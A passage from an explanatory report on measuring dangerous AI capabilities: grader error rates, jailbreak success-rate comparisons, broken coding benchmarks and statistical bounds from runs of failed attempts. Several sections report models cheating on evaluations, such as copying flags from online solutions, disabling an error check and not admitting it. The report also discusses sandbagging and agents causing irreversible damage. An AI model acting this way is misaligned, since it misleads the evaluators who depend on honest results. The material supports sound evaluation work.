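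If c were 0.9 instead, the observed rate would be 18%, which looks almost right. But 8 of those 18 percentage points would come from failures that the grader accepted, so a plausible total doesn't show that the grader works. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. With that grader, a model that is never right scores 30%, and one that is always right scores 90%.

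When real successes are rare, false acceptances can easily outnumber them. At a true success rate of 1%, a grader with s = 0.9 and c = 0.95 reports about 6%, and most of the attempts it accepts are actually failures. Testers therefore have good reason to check the accepted attempts by hand. But if they check only those, the score can only go down, and they learn nothing about s.

Testers who know s and c can work backwards:

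$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). In the first example, it turns the observed 10% back into 20%. However, when the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number no matter how many successes the grader misses, so it doesn't help testers whose grader has accepted nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model grader found no defects in a batch of work by AI agents and human reviewers confirmed 23. A low s also weakens any statistical bound that testers draw from a run of failures.

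The correction is also unstable when s + c − 1 is small. This quantity is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for two model graders on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, one grader's value was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers can give a confident but wrong answer about which model is better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. So a developer that checked its grader on last year's model can't assume that the same error rates apply to this year's.

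### Same answers, different graders

Testers can save a model's answers and regrade them, so the grader's effect is easier to isolate than the effect of a prompt or scaffold. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a large grader effect in their own software. They tested small open-weight models with five versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, their five main models averaged 79.6% across four of the versions. With the fifth, which included an instruction to reason before answering, the average fell to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

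The scoring program accepted an answer only if the text, or its last line, began with the right letter. Models that reason first tend to begin with a word such as "Let" and put the letter inside a sentence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same text for phrases such as "the correct answer is", the average rose to 75.5%. When they instead had each model add a single letter to the end of its saved reasoning, the average rose to 80.8%.

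Asking a model to reason first is an ordinary elicitation technique, so a team that improved its prompt but forgot about the grader could conclude that elicitation had made the model worse. Here, the score was below chance, which suggested that something was broken, but a score of zero on a hacking task wouldn't suggest this because the task has no comparable level of chance.

A model grader's verdicts also depend on how its prompt is worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in the benchmark HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses using 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the prompts. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing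 moved this share by up to 20.1 percentage points. Some of the strictest prompts called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of, for example, a "senior AI safety evaluator".

The effect was much smaller for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Copyright requests, a quarter of the benchmark, probably caused most of the overall variation, since their rate moved by 39.6 percentage points. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points, but that is large relative to their average of 5.5%. Zhang had no human grades to compare with, so we can't tell from the experiment which prompt was right. The experiment also measured willingness to comply, and a grader that checks whether an exploit works may be less sensitive to wording.

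A grader's average scores can stay stable while its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 grade two models' answers to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model grader decides which of two answers is better. Yorke used eight set-ups, which varied the criteria, the description of the task and whether the grader reasoned before its verdict, and ran each at least twice at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

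Rerunning the default set-up unchanged gave a different outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of the prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. Telling the grader to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, again with little effect on the overall score. Asking for a verdict without any reasoning changed 41.6% of outcomes and lowered the score by about four points, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

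Most of these changes were on close calls. In the default set-up, 43.4% of tied prompts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest winners. It is often easier to tell whether an exploit worked than which of two essays is better, so a fifth is probably too high an estimate for many capability tests. The result still matters when successes are rare. If a model produces one usable weapons protocol in 500 attempts, the conclusion depends on a single verdict, which could change on a rerun even if the average stays steady.

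### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Safeguard tests often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with. Developers use these rates to argue that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence often doesn't support such conclusions, because studies count different events as successes and use different prompts and numbers of attempts.

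In one study, a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an established one on 31%. But the new attack generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one, while the established attack generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the attack.

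Chouldechova and colleagues tested how far repetition alone could go by sending each harmful request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with no attack and high randomness. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier comparison of 17 attacks, which also allowed about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best attack on that model. The graders were not identical, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the other attacks did worse than repeating the request.

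The requests may not be harmful. The earlier comparison included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Its ten requests about political activities were supposed to break OpenAI's usage policy, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly do so in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and a low rate on mild requests is little evidence of how the model would respond to severe ones.

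Grader error can also make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's responses. If the grader counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes for one model, the observed success rate is 60%. If it counts 76% and 16% for the other, the observed rate is 46%. The network's guidance recommends using the same grader and rubric for every model, but the same grader can still be biased differently for different models.

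Published results contain similar reversals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time and on Claude Haiku 24% of the time, according to a rule-based grader. With a ChatGPT grader, the rates were 36% and 64%, which reversed the order. In another case, a grader that looked for fixed phrases found no successes for one attack on any model, while a different grader found success rates as high as 43%. The people who reported that contrast had built the second grader, which may also make mistakes, but the zeros were clearly not enough to show that the attack didn't work.

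Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. But a claim that attacks rarely succeed depends on a rate, so whoever makes it has to state the requests, the number of attempts and the grader's error rates.

### Correct solutions that fail

In coding tests, the grader is usually a set of small programs that check whether the model's code behaves as required. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these 138 in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each audited task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs,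 and the checks failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the rest of the benchmark probably has a smaller share of faulty tests. But 59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, and if a model couldn't pass any of those honestly, its highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so faulty tests may explain much of their apparent remaining weakness.

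OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a detail from the software's release notes. The checks required this detail, but the instructions didn't mention it. A model could therefore fail some tasks on this benchmark despite doing correct work, and pass others because it had seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have checks that are too strict, and others test so little that an incomplete solution can pass.

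Strict graders may underrate strong models more than weak ones, because strong models are more likely to find a correct solution that the test's author didn't foresee. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, is now considered solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a new scaffold than in the original one, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand.

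### Successes that are not genuine

Agents can also satisfy a grader without doing the task. In 2025, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for such cases. On Cybench, GPT-5 had found flags in online solutions three times and o3 once. On a coding benchmark, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that wouldn't have worked as a real repair. In one, it disabled the line that reported the error.

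Another CAISI test asked models to exploit a known flaw and make a server stop responding. GPT-4o sent endless random data until the server was overwhelmed, and the grader counted this as a success, although it didn't show that the model could exploit the flaw. An attacker who only wanted the server offline might not care about the difference, so testers need to decide in advance whether they are measuring a model's skill at exploiting the flaw or the damage it can do.

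CAISI found successful cheating fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess flags on at least one Cybench task, and none of the guesses worked. AISI later tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, which it defines as going outside a task's scope or taking a prohibited action. All five tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. AISI knows of no undetected cheating in its reported results.

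False successes make a model look more capable, but the cheating behind them can also lead testers to conclude wrongly that it lacks an ability. A model that uses its budget to guess flags has less left for hacking. Testers also have to decide what to do with a cheated run. If GPT-5 copies a flag from a website, nobody learns whether it could have solved the challenge, and recording a failure assumes that it couldn't. Testers can avoid that assumption by closing the loophole and rerunning the task.

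### Human grades and transcripts

The network recommends checking a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. But when successes are rare, the sample may contain almost none. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, ten of which succeed, and the grader marks all 1,000 as failures. A random sample of 100 attempts will contain one success on average, and about a third of such samples will contain none. A human checking one of those samples would agree with the grader on every attempt, even though the grader had missed all ten successes.

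A better check is to give the grader answers known to be correct, such as solutions by human experts in several styles, and count how many it accepts. This serves the same purpose as evidence of assay sensitivity in a drug trial. Graders' error rates vary with the model being graded, so testers should also include correct answers from the model they are testing, if they can find any.

The transcripts of failed runs can reveal refusals and correct work that the grader rejected. CAISI used a language model to search its transcripts and had people confirm every successful cheat that it reported, but warns that the search may have missed others. CyberScoop quotes AISI as finding that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so testers need to keep the commands an agent ran as well as its explanations.

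Human graders disagree too. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, researchers working with AI agents classified 200 tasks as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks counted 249. The engineers chose weak checks as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researchers did so in 4.1%. More reviewers can settle some of these disagreements, but not one about what should count as success. If a model writes a weapons protocol with one step missing, an expert can identify the missing step. But whether the protocol is still dangerous depends on the user's ability to fill that gap, which neither the transcript nor the expert's grade can show.

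## What does a run of failures prove statistically?

Suppose a model makes 300 attempts at a hacking task and fails every one. The testers have read the transcripts and found no refusals, broken tools or grading mistakes. The model might be unable to do the task, or it might succeed so rarely that 300 attempts were too few to produce a success. No number of failures can rule out the second possibility, but a long run limits how high the success rate could plausibly be.

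### The 3/n bound

Let p be the model's chance of success on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail 300 times running in only 4.9% of such tests. To find the limit, testers work out which success rate would make their run of failures a one-in-twenty event:

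$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper limit.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate is above the limit for n attempts, testers will see n straight failures less than 5% of the time. The 95% isn't the chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the model had the ability.

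Ten failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts when CAISI tested it. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail 35% of the time, so CAISI could easily have recorded no completed attacks. The step count would still have been a warning, since the model reached step 17 on average.

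Medical researchers use the same bound when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. In a capability test, thoroughness depends partly on how many real successes the grader recognises. If it catches only a share s of them, the chance of seeing no successes rises to (1 − sp)^n and the bound weakens to about 3/(ns). With s = 0.5, 300 failures show only that the rate is probably below 2%. To judge whether a disease has gone from an area, *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* uses a version of this formula that also allows for false positives. Testers can't calculate the bound without measuring s.

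### An attacker with more tries

A model with a success rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of failing all 300 attempts in a test. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts with the same model has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers would have made no mistake, and their upper limit of 1% on the success rate would be correct. But a reader would be badly wrong to conclude from "no successes in 300 attempts" that an attacker would fail too.

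Matching the attacker's number of attempts isn't enough either. After n failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still high enough that n further attempts would include a success 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of succeeding, testers need about 28.4 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is about 28,400. AISI paid $10 or so on average for an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and at that price the test would cost around $284,000. A large developer could afford this for one task but probably not for hundreds.

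These calculations assume a single success rate, but most tests include many tasks that vary in difficulty. Jiang and colleagues point out that putting the average rate into the formula can then overstate pass@k. For example, a model with a 0.5% success rate on each of 100 tasks will solve about 99 of them if given 1,000 attempts at each. A model with a 50% rate on one task and zero on the rest has the same average but will solve only one. An attacker who needs only one weakness may prefer the second model, which will probably succeed at that one task within two attempts.

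Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast a model's success over many attempts from a much smaller number. They fit a curve to the spread of success rates across tasks and make most of their attempts on the tasks with the fewest successes, because those tasks largely determine the result when the number of attempts is large. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, their forecasts were closer to the results of 10,000 recorded attempts per task than those of two earlier methods, one of which consistently underestimated success over many attempts. But if a model has failed every attempt at every task, the best-fitting curve puts every success rate at zero, so the forecast is zero for any number of attempts.

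Anthropic researchers found a way to get more information from failures. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so testers can calculate how likely it is to write a given harmful text even if it never does during the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each request was to produce harmful text, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the probability for the single most dangerous request, they underestimated it 34% of the time.

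This method is a large improvement on counting failures, but it works most easily when testers can write down the harmful text or a telltale keyword in advance. An agent can break into a network through too many sequences of commands for anyone to list them all and add up their probabilities. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble those in the test and that the attacker doesn't learn from failed ones.

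### Assuming that the capability is present

In most experiments, researchers start by assuming that there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. A small study will often find none, which favors anyone who wants a null result. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, reverse the starting point. They choose a threshold p₀, assume that the model succeeds at least that often, and reject this assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. With a threshold of 1%, ten failures in ten attempts are not enough to reject it, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all ten attempts 90% of the time. A developer who wants to claim that a model's success rate is below the threshold therefore has a reason to run a larger test.

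Veterinary scientists have worked this way for decades. To show that a region's cattle are free of an infection, they assume that it is present at some low level, the "design prevalence", and calculate the probability that their survey would have missed it. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of such methods, note that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Capability testers could not check every case even in principle, because there is no limit to the number of attempts a model could make.

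Testers can allow some successes. One genuine success refutes the claim that a model can't do the task, but the model's success rate may still be below the threshold. The next table shows three rules that each have less than a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model whose success rate is at the 1% threshold.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
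|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The last two columns give each test's power, its chance of concluding "below 1%" when that is true. The rule that needs the fewest attempts will fail to clear about a quarter of the models that succeed once in a thousand attempts. If the true success rate is half the threshold, none of these tests is likely to clear the model.

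Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. If a developer hasn't stated a threshold success rate, p₀, someone has to infer it from the developer's policy, and a more lenient reading could make the same test look adequate. Developers could avoid disputes over the threshold by stating it themselves.

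#### Stopping early

Testers can save attempts by checking the evidence as they go. In a sequential probability ratio test, they compare two success rates, such as 1% and 0.1%, and track the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the higher rate to their probability under the lower rate. Every failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and every success multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, they conclude that the rate is low when the ratio falls below 1/19 and that it is high when the ratio rises above 19.

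A model that never succeeds will pass after 326 attempts. If it succeeds once, it needs about 254 more attempts to pass, and if it succeeds twice within the first 180 or so, the test ends with the opposite conclusion. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the test takes a little over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the 628 in the table, with similar error rates. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average reductions of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

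The stopping rule has to account for every success, including those the team attributes to a faulty set-up. Suppose a team runs batches of 299 attempts, and after any success it finds a fault in the set-up, fixes it and starts a new batch. If the model's true success rate stays at 1%, each batch has a 5% chance of containing no successes, and the team has a 40% chance of getting at least one such batch in ten. This is true even if every fault is real and the team is honest. But if the team publishes only the last batch, readers will take 1% as a 95% upper limit, when the method that produced it goes wrong far more than 5% of the time.

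#### Several capabilities at once

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities. If a model has 20 of them, each at exactly the threshold rate, and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, the developer has a 64% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one is absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each test must meet a 0.25% standard instead of 5%. At a 1% threshold, this raises the number of failures needed per capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a correction based on Simes's method, which ranks the results by strength and applies the full Bonferroni standard only to the strongest, with a looser standard for each one after.

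Whether a developer needs a correction depends on what it will do with the results. If it plans to release the model only when all 20 tests find nothing, it doesn't need one, because a model with even one capability at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. If it decides on each safeguard separately, for example dropping the biology filter when the biology test finds nothing, it does need one, because it has 20 chances to drop a safeguard it should have kept.

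*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. Testers in these experiments start by assuming that the model gives no help, so a strict correction can hide a real risk. If testers instead start by assuming that the capability is present, a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

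An upper limit doesn't tell a regulator how much to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tries to measure this by comparing two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output. Under one, the rate is p, which is too high. Under the other, it is an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. After n attempts with no harmful output, the likelihood ratio is

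$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

The regulator updates their belief by multiplying the odds that the model is dangerous by Λ₀. Suppose they start at even odds and see a clean result from 520 attempts. If a dangerous model would succeed on 1% of attempts and the alternative is 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.07, and the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. The evidence is weaker when the rates are this low because a clean result is likely under both hypotheses.

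Kaur calculates how many clean attempts are necessary for a given change in the odds when r is one half.

| Result wanted | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Chance of a clean result at rate p is under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

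The size of change a regulator should demand depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the regulator should want those odds cut a hundredfold. That takes 915 attempts at a rate of 1%, which is feasible, but about 92,000 at 0.01%.

Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. With that ceiling, testers cannot even halve the odds if the dangerous rate is below about

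$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000 \times (1-r)} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one in 72,000. Below that rate, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger benchmarks of this kind and find other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related risk is that rare, since the rates are mostly unmeasured. The ceiling suits short prompts better than long hacking runs. A team that can afford only 1,000 runs reaches the same barrier at about 0.14%.

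The analyst also chooses the hypotheses, so two analysts can honestly report different amounts of evidence from the same clean result. If a dangerous model would succeed 1% of the time, halving the odds that the model is dangerous takes 138 clean attempts when the safe model's rate is 0.5%, 69 when it is zero, and 687 when it is 0.9%. For a claim that a model lacks a capability altogether, zero is arguably the natural comparison, and using it would lower Kaur's barrier to about one in 144,000.

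Kaur concludes that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. If a dangerous model produces harmful outputs on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. This is less surprising than it sounds, because by Kaur's formula both results favour the safer model, which should produce about 2.6 harmful outputs in 520 attempts, compared with about five for the dangerous one. Kaur separately considers whether a model can produce the output at all. For that question, a reproduced success is strong evidence, but a clean result is almost no evidence if success would be rare even for a capable model.

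### Better tests instead of larger ones

Kaur's formula applies to any way of testing a model, including a skilled team that adapts its attacks. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure succeeds against a model with the capability, and q₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against a model without it. One failure multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed campaign divides those odds by nine. If q₁ and q₀ are 0.1% and 0.05% for each prompt in a benchmark, about 4,400 prompts would all have to fail to reduce the odds as much.

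A failure is evidence only if the procedure's success rate differs between models that have the capability and models that lack it. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure against a new model is no evidence either way. If the rates are 90% against models with the capability and 85% against models without it, five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than one failure of the procedure that cuts them ninefold. These rates are invented to illustrate the formula. Real ones would be hard to measure, especially q₀, because someone has to be sure that a model lacks the capability.

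To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, meaning a model known to have the capability. AISI recently had one for Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successes show that the tools and the grader worked, so the failures are good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is less capable than the other two on this kind of task. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is below a danger threshold, because a model slightly weaker than GPT-6 Astra might fail Zero Energy every time and still be able to break into most companies. The best control would therefore be a model just above the threshold.

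If the new model recognises the test and deliberately fails, while the control did its best, q₁ will be too high and the failure will look more informative than it is.

A skilled campaign also changes what counts as a trial. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. To count a second trial, the team has to start again with a different operator or a new random seed and carry nothing over. Treating the 100 messages as 100 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

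Other researchers try to find rare outputs with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers draw answers from a second model that produces harmful text more often. If the second model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) work without a second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They watch the original model's internal activity as it writes, and devote more of their sampling to unfinished answers that seem likely to turn harmful.

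Both approaches estimate rare probabilities more efficiently than plain repetition, so Kaur's barrier may not hold for testers with enough access to the model. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that such estimates can come out as zero for the rarest events. A tester who gets a zero must then work out whether the harmful output is that unlikely or the search went in the wrong direction.

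### Eight test suites

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used safety test suites. The table covers five of them. The last column gives the chance that each suite would detect the difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% harm rate.

| Suite | Prompts | Upper limit after a clean result | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of detecting a halved rate |
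|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 77.9% | 14.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73.1% | not given |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 59.3% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to make a clean result unlikely if the true rate is 1%. None has enough to do the same for a rate of 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than putting a limit on one model's rate. An 80% chance of detecting the difference in the last column would take about 3,700 prompts per model, more than any of the suites contains. So a developer that finds no significant difference between an old model and a new one on AdvBench has learned little about whether safety improved or got worse.

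The audit's results depend essentially on the number of prompts alone, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. Some of the suites don't measure harm directly. XSTest uses safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe to release. None of the eight can support a claim about capability, since a model may refuse every prompt in AdvBench and still be able to answer them.

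### When attempts fail for the same reason

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent, which is false when failures share one cause, such as Oak's sandbagging or a missing program.

Usually the dependence is only partial. Suppose a model can solve 1% of all possible hacking tasks, each half of the time, and can never solve the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.5%. If testers pick 300 tasks at random and try each once, they will see 300 failures 22% of the time, as before. If they pick 10 tasks at random and try each 30 times, they will see the same 300 failures 90% of the time, because they probably won't pick a task the model can solve.

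Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of attempts per group, such as repeated runs of one task or rewordings of one prompt, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would give about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Kaur cautions that using this reduced number in the earlier formulas gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

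Published results rarely contain enough information to make the correction. Across nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total. It was in Anthropic's card for Claude 2, where the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader would need that figure because users receive individual responses.

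Testers can measure how strongly repeated runs resemble each other. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office-software tasks, with a fresh copy of the database each time, and recorded when they caused irreversible damage. This tested behaviour, not capability, but the statistical problem is the same. Across 100 combinations of model and task, the correlation between repeated runs was about 0.21. With 16 runs of each of 20 tasks, a correlation of that size would make the 320 runs equivalent to about 77 independent ones.

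No combination in Khurdi's main test caused damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and testers would need 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. In an earlier set of 13 combinations that had caused damage, a single run would have missed it 80% of the time. The figure was 57.5% in the test meant to confirm this result, but Khurdi reported that test as underpowered because he found only five damaging combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight he had set in advance.

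Testers therefore need both more tasks and more runs per task, and must divide a limited budget between the two. Vets face the same choice between visiting more farms and testing more animals on each. Meletis and colleagues say that the simplest assumptions, such as every animal having the same chance of infection, usually don't hold, but that vets can use this by testing the animals most at risk. Capability testers could likewise make extra attempts on tasks where the model came close to succeeding. Failures on those tasks are more informative, although the results no longer estimate the average success rate across all tasks.

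Dependence between attempts also affects an attacker's chance of success. If a model fails because of something that stays the same on every attempt, an attacker who repeats the same request 1,000 times will fail every time. But an attacker can also read the error message and change the approach. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this kind of learning from their forecasts. So the 99.3% in the earlier example could be too high for an attacker who only repeats the request, while one who adapts may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

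### Whose success rate is it?

Even with perfectly independent attempts, p depends on more than the model. Kaur points out that it also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers have in mind and the way they sample, so it can change while the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart similarly point out that a score on one set of cybersecurity questions predicts performance on other questions from that set, but real attackers don't choose their targets from it.

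The 3/n bound therefore supports claim 2, that the model rarely succeeds under this specification. It can't support claim 3, which also covers prompts, scaffolds and budgets that the testers didn't try, and it provides even less support for claim 4. More attempts make claim 2 more precise but don't help establish claims 3 or 4. For example, a team could run GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones 3,000 times with 10 million tokens per attempt, see every attempt fail, and correctly conclude that the success rate at that budget is below 0.1%, even though the model can finish the attack with more tokens.

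## Does "no significant difference" in a human study show that a model gives no help?

A hacking agent can attack a network by itself, but growing a virus still requires a person to work in a laboratory. When a danger depends on human work like this, testers need to know how much a model helps people, as well as what it can do alone. They can measure this with an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the model.

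Uplift studies involve choices about people as well as the choices in every capability test. A beginner may not know what to ask a model or notice when it is wrong, while an expert may hardly need it. Training in how to prompt the model and the time allowed can both change what either gets from it. The control group, which works without the model, normally has the internet. But search engines now display AI-written answers, and if control participants read them, the two groups will look more alike. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by the control group and model updates during the study among the threats to such trials. Researchers also have to choose a primary outcome, the one result on which they will base their main conclusion.

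The choice of model can make a large difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning program. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task was harmless and the study was a pilot, but it suggests that a finding of "no effect" could quickly go out of date.

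### What a non-significant result leaves open

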